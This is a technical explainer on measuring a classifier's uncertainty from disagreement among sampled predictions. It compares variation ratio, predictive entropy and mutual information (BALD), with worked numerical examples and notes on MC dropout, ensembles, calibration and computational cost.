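# Measuring uncertainty by disagreement among sampled predictions: variation ratio, mutual information and predictive entropy

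## How repeated predictions reveal uncertainty

Uncertainty estimation in machine learning gives each of a model's predictions a number that indicates how far to trust it. One family of methods gets this number by running the model several times on the same input, with something random redrawn for each run, and measuring how much the predictions vary. Each run, or pass, produces one sampled prediction, and T is the number of passes. If a hundred passes over a photograph all give "cat", the predictions do not vary. If sixty give "cat" and forty give "fox", either the photograph is ambiguous or the model has not learned enough to distinguish a cat from a fox in it.

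Three measures commonly summarize the spread as a single number. The variation ratio measures how often the passes differ from the most common answer. Predictive entropy measures how evenly the averaged probabilities are distributed over the possible answers, and mutual information measures how much the passes differ from one another. Gal's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), compares the three for neural networks.

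### Why one confident output can be wrong

Much of the evidence comes from classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural-network classifier first computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$. The softmax function then converts the scores into class probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of 6, 3 and 0 become 95%, 5% and a fraction of a percent. The results are positive and add up to one, so people often read them as statements of confidence.

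There are two reasons not to treat softmax probabilities as a measure of a model's uncertainty. First, the probabilities cover only the classes on the list. Gal imagines a website that names the breed of a dog from a photograph, and a visitor who uploads a picture of a cat. Softmax still divides the full 100% among dog breeds. Second, training shapes the scores only near the training data. Further out, the scores are extrapolated, and the exponential in softmax turns a wide gap between two of them into near certainty. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) sketches an idealised two-class problem in which a point far from all the training data gets probability 1 for one of the classes.

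Real networks do much the same. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then fed it random noise. The probability it gave its top class averaged 91% on the noise, 92% on printed letters, and 86% on genuine digits that it misread. This also happens with ordinary inputs. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) reproduce two ordinary test photographs that a strong image classifier got wrong, labelling one "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and the other "stone wall" with 88%.

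The top probability is still useful. Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that it tends to be lower for wrong predictions than for right ones, so it can separate the two groups fairly well even when it is a misleading estimate of the chance of being right. One minus the top probability is the simplest single-pass score, meaning an uncertainty score computed from one ordinary run of the model. It requires no extra runs, so a method that needs many is worth using only if it performs better.

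### Three sources of sampled predictions

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training examples. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on. In their method, Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, each pass switches off a new random selection of units, so T passes use T thinned versions of the same trained network, without changing its stored weights. They justified this by showing that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference, which keeps a probability distribution over possible weights instead of a single best setting. Each pass then counts as a draw from an approximation to that distribution.

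Gal and Ghahramani tested a digit classifier on an image of a 1, rotated step by step through twelve positions, with 100 passes at each. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. Near the middle of the sequence, the score ranges for the competing digits overlapped, and a single pass could give almost any probability to the winning class. One pass might therefore have given a confident 5, even though the full hundred gave no stable answer. Gal and Ghahramani suggest that in such cases the model should pass the image to a person for labelling.

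A deep ensemble is another way to get repeated predictions, but it takes more computation. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks separately on the same task, five by default, and take one prediction from each. The networks share a design and a full set of training data, but they start from different random weights and see the training examples in different orders, so they end up with different weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried giving each network its own random resample of the data, an older method for building ensembles, but this made results worse; such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. All the randomness enters before the networks are used, so the same five trained networks always give the same five answers to an input, and getting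 a sixth answer requires training a sixth network.

MC dropout explores alternatives less widely than an ensemble of networks trained from different starting weights. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) relate this difference to the many separate solutions that a large network can reach in training. Networks with different starting weights tend to settle in different solutions. MC dropout varies the network around just one, so its predictions are more alike and tend to understate uncertainty far from the training data. Their spread also depends on the dropout rate, which engineers often choose for other reasons.

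With a language model, the passes usually differ because of random sampling. The model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a softmax distribution over possible next tokens, and the software draws one at random. Asking the same question ten times can therefore produce ten different answers, even though the model's weights stay fixed. These answers reflect the probabilities that one model assigns, whereas passes from an ensemble come from several models that the training data did not rule out. Repeated answers may also differ only in wording, a complication that classifiers with a fixed list of labels do not have.

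However repeated predictions are produced, their disagreement cannot reveal an error they all share. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed letters to an ensemble trained on digits, the networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Every answer was wrong because the networks could only answer with digits, but their agreement gave no sign of the error.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

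Spread among the predictions can have two kinds of cause, and most of the debate over the three measures concerns this distinction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. More training data could remove only the epistemic kind. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of each. Whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails is aleatoric, because even the best model of the coin gives only probabilities. Whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail" is epistemic for anyone who does not speak Swahili. A person may be equally unsure in both cases, but a dictionary would settle the second.

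A single probability doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome and how much from lack of knowledge. Suppose that one forecaster has established that a coin is fair, while another regards every possible bias as equally likely. Both give heads a probability of one half. If we repeatedly sample the probability of heads from each forecaster's beliefs, we get one half every time from the first and values anywhere between zero and one from the second. This is the main theoretical reason for running a model several times when one run already gives a probability.

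Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the chosen model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes that overlap when the model has one measurement of each object, so that objects in the overlap are aleatorically uncertain. A second measurement may separate the classes completely. This removes the ambiguity, but the model now has more to learn and needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty rises. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that even a coin's fall could be predicted better than chance by someone who knew its full physical state. Similarly, Gal declines to call aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible" because a more precise instrument can reduce it.

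The claim that more data could remove epistemic uncertainty also needs qualifying. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not aleatoric, yet cannot be removed by any amount of the kind of data the model receives in use, although one observation obtained in a different way would remove it. Collecting more of the usual data doesn't help if none of it bears on the fact in doubt. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more than two distinct quantities. The terms are still useful as a rough guide to what to do next, provided nobody treats them as fixed properties of an input.

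### From a score to a decision

A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Among all the inputs for which it gives its answer a probability of 80%, the answer is right about 80% of the time. Calibration is separate from accuracy, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues stress, and also from the ability to pick out errors. A classifier that is right on 70% of inputs and reports 70% confidence for every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find its mistakes. If a classifier instead reports 99% whenever it is right and 95% whenever it is wrong, it is badly calibrated, yet anyone who knew the pattern could find every mistake.

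A model that is well calibrated on one set of data may not stay calibrated under distribution shift, when the data it receives in use differ from the data its developers trained and tested it on. The cat on the dog website is an extreme example, and a medical scan containing a structure absent from the training scans is a more serious one. Developers can often repair calibration on familiar data by rescaling the scores, but Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the corrected model can still be confidently wrong after a shift.

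These points matter most when a system must act on each input immediately. In a one-pass decision, the system decides once, as each input arrives, whether to accept the model's prediction, refer the input to a person or query its label, without comparing the input with later ones. "One-pass" refers to the stream of inputs, not the number of model runs, so a system may run the model fifty times on an input and still make a one-pass decision about it. The usual rule compares the uncertainty score with a fixed threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system accepts the prediction, so a stricter threshold lowers coverage and sends more work to people.

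A fixed threshold works only if the same score always indicates the same degree of uncertainty. Gal gives an example from regression, where the model predicts a quantity instead of a class and the standard deviation of the prediction serves as the score. Suppose a test input scores 5. If nearly all the inputs in a held-out set scored between 0.2 and 2, the model is unusually uncertain about this one. If a different model gave most held-out inputs scores between 10 and 15, a score of 5 means that model is fairly sure. Someone who can wait to collect a thousand inputs and review the fifty most uncertain needs only their order, but someone who must decide about each input as it arrives also needs the scale.

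### AUROC and the risk-coverage curve

The most common test of an uncertainty score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which depends only on how the score ranks predictions. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction scores as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. A score that carries no information gets 50%, and one that ranks every wrong prediction above every right one gets 100%. For example, if two wrong predictions have uncertainty scores of 0.6 and 0.3, and three right ones have scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the wrong prediction has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right prediction, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%.

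Doubling every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, so AUROC can compare measures with different scales, but it cannot show whether a threshold chosen last month still works today. It also does not reflect how rare errors are. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit experiment, only 1.7% of predictions were wrong, and the top probability reached an AUROC of 97%. The same score reached only 48% on a stricter summary that accounts for how many flagged predictions are errors, where 100% is perfect. When errors are this rare, flagging even a small fraction of the correct predictions can produce more false alarms than detected errors.

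A risk-coverage curve is closer to what an operator experiences. One sorts the predictions from least to most uncertain, accepts them in that order, and plots the error rate among those accepted (the risk) against coverage. In the example of five, the first two accepted predictions are right, so the risk is zero at 40% coverage. The third is wrong, so the risk rises to one in three at 60%. It then falls to one in four at 80% and ends at two in five, the model's overall error rate, when the system accepts everything. A more accurate model therefore has an advantage on this curve even if its uncertainty score sorts errors no better, which complicates comparisons between, say, an ensemble and a single network.

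### What the measures are for

Researchers judge the measures by three uses, and a measure that does well in one may do badly in another. One use is catching wrong predictions, so that likely errors can go to a person or a slower system. The cause of the uncertainty hardly matters here, because an ambiguous input and one the model hasn't learned to handle both produce mistakes. AUROC and risk-coverage curves are the natural tests for this use.

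Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task from detecting wrong predictions. The goal is to identify inputs from outside the range of the training data, whatever the model's answer, so AUROC measures how well a score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Epistemic uncertainty should be the better signal here. If a model was trained on digits, a score that responds to ambiguity will flag a badly smudged digit as well as a picture of a cat, even though the digit is a familiar kind of input.

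The remaining use is active learning, which means choosing what to label. Labels can be expensive, as in Gal's example of an expert who must annotate medical scans one at a time. An uncertainty score ranks the unlabelled examples, the expert labels those at the top, and the developers retrain the model and repeat. The goal is higher accuracy from the same number of labels. Gillis and Trappenberg note that a score that mixes the two kinds of uncertainty can waste the expert's time on ambiguous inputs from which the model has little left to learn. Most such systems rank a whole pool before they choose, but when examples arrive in a stream and do not come back, the decision to request a label must also be made in one pass.

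## The three measures, with worked numbers

All three measures start from the same grid of numbers. When a classifier with C classes makes T passes over an input, each pass adds a row of C probabilities that sum to one. Let $p_{t,c}$ be the probability that pass $t$ gives to class $c$, and let $\bar p_c$ be the average of that column:

$$\bar p_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{t,c}$$

Predictive entropy depends only on the grid's column averages, while mutual information also depends on the separate rows. One common version of the variation ratio depends only on the top class in each row.

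### Freeman's variation ratio

The variation ratio comes from a 1965 statistics textbook by Linton Freeman. It describes data that fall into categories with no natural order, such as answers to a survey question. Wilcox (1967), in *Indices of Qualitative Variation*, gives Freeman's formula as

$$v = 1 - \frac{f_m}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of cases and $f_m$ is the number in the most common category, the mode. The ratio is simply the share of cases outside the mode. If 60 of 100 people give the same answer, $v$ is 0.4, however the other 40 divide. Freeman meant it as a guide to how well the mode sums up a set of data.

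The ratio is 0 when every case falls in one category, but it can never reach 1, because the mode always contains some cases. With $C$ categories its maximum is $1 - 1/C$, which is 0.5 for two categories and 0.9 for ten. Wilcox multiplied the ratio by $C/(C-1)$ so that it runs from 0 to 1 for any number of categories. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) applies the same correction to a classifier's probabilities. For a fixed number of classes, the correction keeps inputs in the same order but changes their scores, so a two-class threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.8.

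The same work describes a "universal" variation ratio that also accounts for ties for the top class. With two classes, an exact tie scores 1, but a split of 50.1% to 49.9% scores about 0.67. A threshold between those values would separate two inputs whose predictions are split almost identically.

Freeman's formula counts cases, so applying it to a neural network means turning each pass into a case with one category. The simplest way is to use the class to which the pass gives the highest probability, as if each pass cast a vote. If $n_c$ passes vote for class $c$, the vote variation ratio is

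$$V_{\text{vote}} = 1 - \frac{\max_c n_c}{T}$$

### Shannon's entropy

Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948, in a mathematical theory of communication. For a list of probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_C$ it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where a class with probability zero contributes nothing. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits. Many programs use natural logarithms instead and give it in nats, with 1 bit equal to about 0.693 nats. Wilcox quotes an explanation by Virginia Senders, the author of another statistics textbook, in which entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the right alternative. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits. The maximum for C classes is $\log_2 C$, which is 1 bit for two classes and about 3.3 bits for ten.

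When a choice is made in stages, the total entropy is the entropy of the first stage plus the entropy of each later stage, weighted by how often that stage is needed. For three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the first stage can settle whether the outcome is the most likely one, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Half the time, a second stage is needed to choose between the other two outcomes, with odds of two to one and an entropy of 0.918 bits. The total is 1 + 0.5 × 0.918, or 1.459 bits, the same as the formula gives for the three outcomes together.

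Predictive entropy applies the formula to the averaged probabilities:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} \bar p_c \log_2 \bar p_c$$

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the probabilities averaged across passes. Averaging the entropies of the individual passes instead gives expected entropy, which is never larger than predictive entropy and is often much smaller.

### Mutual information and BALD

Mutual information entered this field through active learning. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, wanted to find the unlabelled input whose label would teach a model most about its own parameters. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters, such as a network's weights, and $D$ for the data seen so far. The entropy of the probability distribution over $\theta$ measures how unsettled the parameters are. The best input $x$ to label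 is the one whose label $y$ should reduce that entropy most:

$$H[\theta \mid D] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[\theta \mid y, x, D]\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_y$ means an average over the possible labels, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them. Houlsby and colleagues trace the general approach to work by Lindley in 1956, and name MacKay (1992) among those who used the formula directly. The formula is hard to compute because the entropy of a distribution over many parameters is usually intractable, and because the model must be updated once for every possible label of every candidate input.

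They avoided both problems by noting that the expression is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, which is symmetric. The staged property of entropy shows why. The joint entropy of $\theta$ and $y$ is the same whichever of them comes first, so the entropy of $\theta$ plus what then remains of $y$ equals the entropy of $y$ plus what then remains of $\theta$. Rearranging that equation turns the expected fall in uncertainty about the parameters into an expected fall in uncertainty about the label:

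$$H[y \mid x, D] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big]$$

Both terms now concern only a short list of class probabilities. If T passes stand in for the distribution over parameters, the formula becomes predictive entropy minus expected entropy:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the row of probabilities from pass $t$. The result is large when the averaged prediction is uncertain but each pass gives one class a high probability, which can happen only if the passes favor different classes. Houlsby and colleagues therefore named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). They developed it for Gaussian process classifiers, and Gal later calculated the same quantity from MC dropout passes through a neural network.

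Subtracting expected entropy matters because noise varies from one input to another. Houlsby and colleagues compare BALD with maximum entropy sampling, an earlier method that uses only the first term, predictive entropy. That method was designed for regression problems with the same amount of noise everywhere, where expected entropy is constant and leaving it out doesn't change which input is selected. In classification the noise varies, so a learner that uses predictive entropy alone can keep selecting ambiguous inputs for labeling.

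Substituting the entropy formula and collecting terms gives another way to read mutual information:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_{t,c}\,\log_2\frac{p_{t,c}}{\bar p_c}$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Mutual information is therefore the average divergence of the passes from their mean. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all the passes give identical probabilities. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) applies the formula to every pixel, using 30 dropout passes, and notes that the score is zero even if every pass gives a probability of 0.5. The paper treats the score as a measure of epistemic uncertainty alone, an interpretation that other researchers dispute.

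### The dog-and-cat cases

Gal compares the measures on a classifier that sorts photographs into dogs and cats. In the first case, every pass gives "dog" a probability of 1. In the second, every pass gives "dog" and "cat" a probability of 0.5 each. In the third, half the passes give "dog" a probability of 1 and the other half give "cat" a probability of 1.

| Passes, as (dog, cat) | Variation ratio | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
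|---|---|---|---|---|
| all (1, 0) | 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| all (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| half (1, 0), half (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The thesis gives 0.5 in the three places where the table gives 1 bit for predictive entropy or mutual information. This is a slip, because the formula gives $\log 2$, which is 1 bit or 0.693 nats, and would equal 0.5 only with logarithms to base 4. Gal's comparison still holds with the correct values, but anyone who took 0.5 as the maximum would choose poor thresholds. For example, an averaged prediction of 89% to 11% has a predictive entropy of 0.5 bits, which is only half the true maximum.

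Passes that all give (0.5, 0.5) have the same average as passes of which half are certain of dog and half are certain of cat, as with the two coin forecasters. Of the three measures, only mutual information distinguishes the two cases. In the first case, the prediction is as uncertain as possible, but Gal describes the model as confident about its output because every pass repeats 0.5. In the second case, the passes contradict one another, so the model is also uncertain about its output.

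### Several quantities called "variation ratio"

The variation ratio of 0.5 for passes that all give (0.5, 0.5) depends on how Gal's thesis turns a pass into a case. It does not take the top class. It draws a label at random according to the probabilities from that pass, and then applies Freeman's formula to the T labels. About half the labels are "dog" and half "cat", so the ratio is close to 0.5. As T grows, the share of labels in each class approaches the averaged probability of that class, and the ratio approaches

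$$V_{\text{avg}} = 1 - \max_c \bar p_c$$

This limit is the averaged variation ratio. With only a few passes, the random labels add sampling error. For example, ten labels might split six to four and give 0.4. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (Gal, Islam and Ghahramani, 2017) leaves out the random labels, defines the variation ratio as this limit, and estimates it from the averaged probabilities.

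Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, use "variation ratio" to mean the percentage of passes whose top class differs from the class chosen overall. They refer readers to Gal's thesis for a precise description, but the thesis describes a different version, the one with random labels. The difference can be large. If every pass gives "dog" 0.51 and "cat" 0.49, all the votes go to "dog" and the vote variation ratio is 0, while the averaged variation ratio is 0.49. If every pass gives exactly 0.5 to each, the vote count depends on how the program breaks ties. A program that always picks the first class on the list will return 0, while Gal's method gives about 0.5 for the same photograph.

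A fourth version compares the dropout passes with the network's ordinary prediction, made with dropout off. *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2020) defines both the vote variation ratio and a "variation ratio for original prediction", which is the share of passes whose top class differs from the ordinary prediction. Suppose the ordinary prediction is "cat", while seven of ten dropout passes predict "dog" and the other three predict "cat". The vote variation ratio is 0.3, because three passes differ from the majority, but the variation ratio for original prediction is 0.7, because seven differ from the ordinary prediction. This second ratio can reach 1 if no pass repeats the ordinary prediction. It is the more direct check when a system acts on the ordinary prediction and uses the passes only to decide whether to trust it.

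TorchUncertainty's `VariationRatio` function (*Source code for torch_uncertainty.metrics.classification.variation_ratio*) computes the averaged version by default. A setting makes it instead count the predictions whose top class differs from the class with the highest averaged probability, which need not be the majority choice. The library's *VariationRatioCriterion* counts the predictions that differ from the majority choice.

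These definitions can give three different values for one input. If six passes give (0.55, 0.45) and four give (0.1, 0.9), the first class wins the vote by six to four, but the average is (0.37, 0.63), so the second class has the higher mean probability. The default function returns 0.37, the counting setting returns 0.6, and `VariationRatioCriterion` returns 0.4. The 0.6 exceeds the maximum of Freeman's ratio for two categories. scikit-activeml's `skactiveml.pool.variation_ratios` accepts only the predicted classes, so it can only count votes and avoids this confusion.

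Researchers who study language models have stretched the name further, since sampled sentences rarely match word for word. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) replaces the count of matching classes with a measure of how similar two texts are. In its example, three sampled sentences have similarities of 0.69, 0.69 and 1 to the model's original answer, so the variation ratio for the original prediction is one minus their average, or about 0.21. For the ordinary variation ratio, *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) gives a formula that compares every answer with every other answer:

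$$U = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j\neq i} a(r_i, r_j)$$

Here $r_1, \dots, r_M$ are the sampled answers and $a$ is the similarity of two of them. This score can differ from Freeman's ratio even when the answers are plain class labels and $a$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If nine of ten answers match, each of the nine matches eight of the other nine answers, and the tenth matches none. The average similarity is 0.8 and the score is 0.2, twice Freeman's ratio of 0.1.

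### Ten passes over three inputs

A small example shows how far the measures can diverge on the same passes. A two-class model makes ten passes over each of three inputs:

- Input A gets (0.6, 0.4) every time.
- Input B gets (0.95, 0.05) nine times and (0.05, 0.95) once.
- Input C gets (0.55, 0.45) five times and (0.45, 0.55) five times.

The averages are (0.6, 0.4) for A, (0.86, 0.14) for B and (0.5, 0.5) for C. The expected entropies are 0.971, 0.286 and 0.993 bits. The scores follow from these figures and the vote counts.

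| Measure | A | B | C | Most to least uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote variation ratio | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | C, B, A |
| Averaged variation ratio | 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.5 | C, A, B |
| Predictive entropy (bits) | 0.971 | 0.584 | 1 | C, A, B |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0 | 0.298 | 0.007 | B, C, A |

The two variation ratios rank A and B in opposite orders. Every pass over A predicts the first class, so the vote version is 0, even though each pass gives a 40% probability that this answer is wrong. B scores higher because one of its passes predicts the second class. The averaged version uses the probabilities instead of the votes. B's other nine passes are confident in the first class, so the second class gets only 14% on average, compared with 40% for A. Predictive entropy is also higher for A, for the same reason.

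B ranks last in that order but first by mutual information. Nine passes over B are nearly sure of one class and the tenth is nearly sure of the other, so each pass is confident but their average is less so. The tenth pass contributes 0.242 of B's 0.298 bits of mutual information because it is so far from the average. C's vote is split as evenly as possible, but its passes give almost the same probabilities, each only 0.05 from the average. Almost all of C's predictive entropy is already present in the individual passes, so subtracting expected entropy removes it.

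C also shows that votes are sensitive to small changes in probability near a tie. Suppose the probability of the first class rises by 0.06 in every pass, so five passes give (0.61, 0.39) and five give (0.51, 0.49). All ten now vote the same way, and the vote variation ratio falls from its maximum of 0.5 to 0. The averaged variation ratio falls only to 0.44 and predictive entropy only to 0.99 bits, while mutual information stays at about 0.007. Much larger changes in probability have no effect on the vote count if every pass stays on the same side of the tie.

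We can also use B to check the symmetry behind BALD. If we treat the ten passes as ten equally likely settings of the model's parameters, the uncertainty about which setting is right is $\log_2 10$, or 3.322 bits, before the input is labelled. If the label turns out to be the first class, to which the model assigns probability 0.86, the nine settings that agree become slightly more likely and 3.203 bits remain. If it is the second class, the probability of the setting that disagrees rises from 10% to 68%, and 1.925 bits remain. Weighting the two results by 0.86 and 0.14 gives an expected 3.024 bits after labelling. The expected reduction is therefore 0.298 bits, which equals predictive entropy minus expected entropy.

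The expected fall is zero for A. All ten settings predict the label equally well, so getting it from an expert would not help the model learn which setting is right. It would still be better to check A before B to catch wrong predictions. If the averaged probabilities are accurate, the model's answer is wrong 40% of the time for A and 14% of the time for B.

### When averaged variation ratio and predictive entropy agree

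Averaged variation ratio and predictive entropy put A, B and C in the same order, and with two classes they always will. Let $v$ be the averaged variation ratio. The averaged probabilities are then $1-v$ and $v$, with $v$ between 0 and 0.5, so predictive entropy depends on $v$ alone:

$$h(v) = -v\log_2 v - (1-v)\log_2(1-v)$$

Its slope is

$$h'(v) = \log_2\frac{1-v}{v}$$

which is positive whenever $v$ lies between 0 and 0.5, because $1-v$ is then larger than $v$. Predictive entropy therefore rises whenever the averaged variation ratio rises. The two measures rank any set of inputs identically, including ties, and have the same AUROC and the same risk-coverage curve. Every threshold on one has an exact counterpart on the other: referring inputs with an averaged variation ratio above 0.25 is the same rule as referring those with a predictive entropy above 0.811 bits.

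If a published two-class experiment reports different AUROCs for "variation ratio" and predictive entropy computed from the same passes, its variation ratio must be a variant other than the averaged version, such as one based on counted votes or randomly drawn labels.

The proof covers only order, and the two scales still differ in spacing. Raising $v$ from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.253 bits of entropy, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 adds only 0.029. A and C are 0.1 apart on the averaged variation ratio but have almost the same predictive entropy. An alarm set to sound above 0.98 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit, sounds for every input with a top probability below about 58%.

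With three classes the orders can differ. Compare averaged probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) with (0.6, 0.2, 0.2):

| Averaged probabilities | Averaged variation ratio | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | 1.371 bits |

The averaged variation ratio is higher for (0.5, 0.5, 0) than for (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), because the top class has only an even chance of being right. Predictive entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. For (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), finding out whether the top class is right accounts for 0.971 bits. In the 40% of cases where it is wrong, two classes remain equally likely, which adds 0.4 times 1 bit, for a total of 1.371 bits. For (0.5, 0.5, 0), ruling out one of the likely classes leaves only the other, so the total is 1 bit. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification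 models* points out that a variation ratio ignores how probability is distributed outside the top class, which matters only when there are more than two classes.

The gap can grow with the number of classes. A classifier with 1,000 classes might give its top class 90% and spread the other 10% evenly over the remaining 999. Its predictive entropy is then 1.47 bits, higher than the 1 bit of an even split between two classes. If the probabilities are accurate, the top class is wrong 10% of the time for this classifier and 50% of the time for the even split. The averaged variation ratio is more useful for deciding whether to accept the top answer, because it ranks the even split as more uncertain. Predictive entropy is more informative when someone has to find the right class after rejecting the top one, because choosing between two candidates is much easier than searching through 999.

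## What each measure costs and how many passes it needs

The three measures take almost the same amount of computation, because nearly all of it goes into the passes. T passes take about T times the computation of one. With 20 passes over ten classes, mutual information requires only 210 logarithms, whereas one pass through an image classifier can take billions of multiplications. The program can keep a running total for each class and one for the entropies instead of storing every pass. Even numerical integration, which *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) uses to estimate the entropy of a language model's answers, takes orders of magnitude less computation than generating more answers.

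What an extra pass requires depends on where the randomness comes from. With MC dropout, it takes only more running time, whereas a deep ensemble needs another network to be trained and stored. Providers of language models charge by the token, so twice as many answers cost about twice as much. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) puts the cost of questioning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on five benchmarks at up to $84 with ten answers per question and $168 with twenty. Free-text answers must also be compared to find which ones mean the same thing, and checking every pair takes 45 comparisons for ten answers and 190 for twenty.

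### Waiting time and total computation

Gal acknowledges that running T passes of MC dropout multiplies prediction time by T, but points out that the passes do not depend on one another. A program can batch T copies of the input, apply a different dropout mask to each, and run them all at once on a graphics processor, which takes about as long as a single pass. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025) nevertheless calls the overhead considerable and MC dropout less suitable for practical use.

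Gal's argument is about waiting time, and it holds only when the hardware has spare capacity. A large processor running a small network on one image usually has spare capacity. If one pass already keeps a phone's processor busy, the passes have to run one after another, and twenty passes of 50 milliseconds each take one second. A busy server also has little spare capacity, because other users' inputs already fill its batches. Even when the passes run in parallel, the total computation grows with T, and so does most of the energy use.

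Applying dropout only in the last layers takes much less computation, because the earlier layers give the same output on every pass for a given input and need to run only once. The survey by Gillis and Trappenberg cites evidence that several passes through a last layer with dropout clearly improve on an ordinary softmax, but bring only part of the benefit of dropout throughout the network. *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) develops estimators of the same dropout quantities that need less computation. It also describes ordinary MC dropout as "computationally lightweight", which is fair compared with training five networks but not compared with running one pass.

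### What each measure needs from a pass

The vote variation ratio needs only the top class from each pass, so it can be computed even when an outside provider's model returns answers without probabilities. The usual estimates of predictive entropy, mutual information and the averaged variation ratio need the probability of every class from each pass.

Labels alone can estimate predictive entropy and the averaged variation ratio if each pass draws its label at random from its predicted probabilities, as in Gal's version of the variation ratio, but not if each pass votes for its top class. Let $\mu_c$ be the probability of class $c$ averaged over an unlimited number of passes. With random draws, the share of labels in class $c$ approaches $\mu_c$ as the number of passes grows.

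Mutual information is out of reach with one label per pass, however many passes there are. When each pass draws its weights afresh and then one label, the labels are independent, and the chance of any particular sequence of labels is

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_{y_t}$$

This formula depends only on the averages $\mu_c$. Two models with the same averages therefore produce any given sequence of labels equally often, even if the passes agree perfectly in one model and disagree in the other. Gal's two uncertain dog-and-cat cases have mutual information of 0 and 1 bit, but the labels alone look like fair coin tosses in both.

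Drawing a second label from the same weights removes the difficulty in this example. Two labels from one pass match half the time if every pass gives (0.5, 0.5), and always match if every pass is certain. Ten pairs would all match about once in a thousand attempts if every pass gave (0.5, 0.5). Repeated answers from a single language model do not help here, because they don't show what other plausible weights would predict.

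### How precise a vote count is

The vote variation ratio moves in steps of 1/T. With two classes, ten passes can give only 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, so thresholds of 0.12 and 0.18 amount to the same rule. Let $p$ be the true share of dissent, meaning the share of an unlimited number of passes whose top class differs from the most common one. If the passes are independent, the standard error, or typical size of the sampling error, is close to

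$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{T}}$$

For $p = 0.1$, the standard error is 0.095 with ten passes, nearly as large as $p$ itself, and 0.03 with a hundred. Halving the error takes four times as many passes.

The formula is less accurate near a tie, because whichever class leads in the sample counts as the majority, which lowers the ratio. When two classes are tied, the true ratio is 0.5, but ten votes give 0.38 on average.

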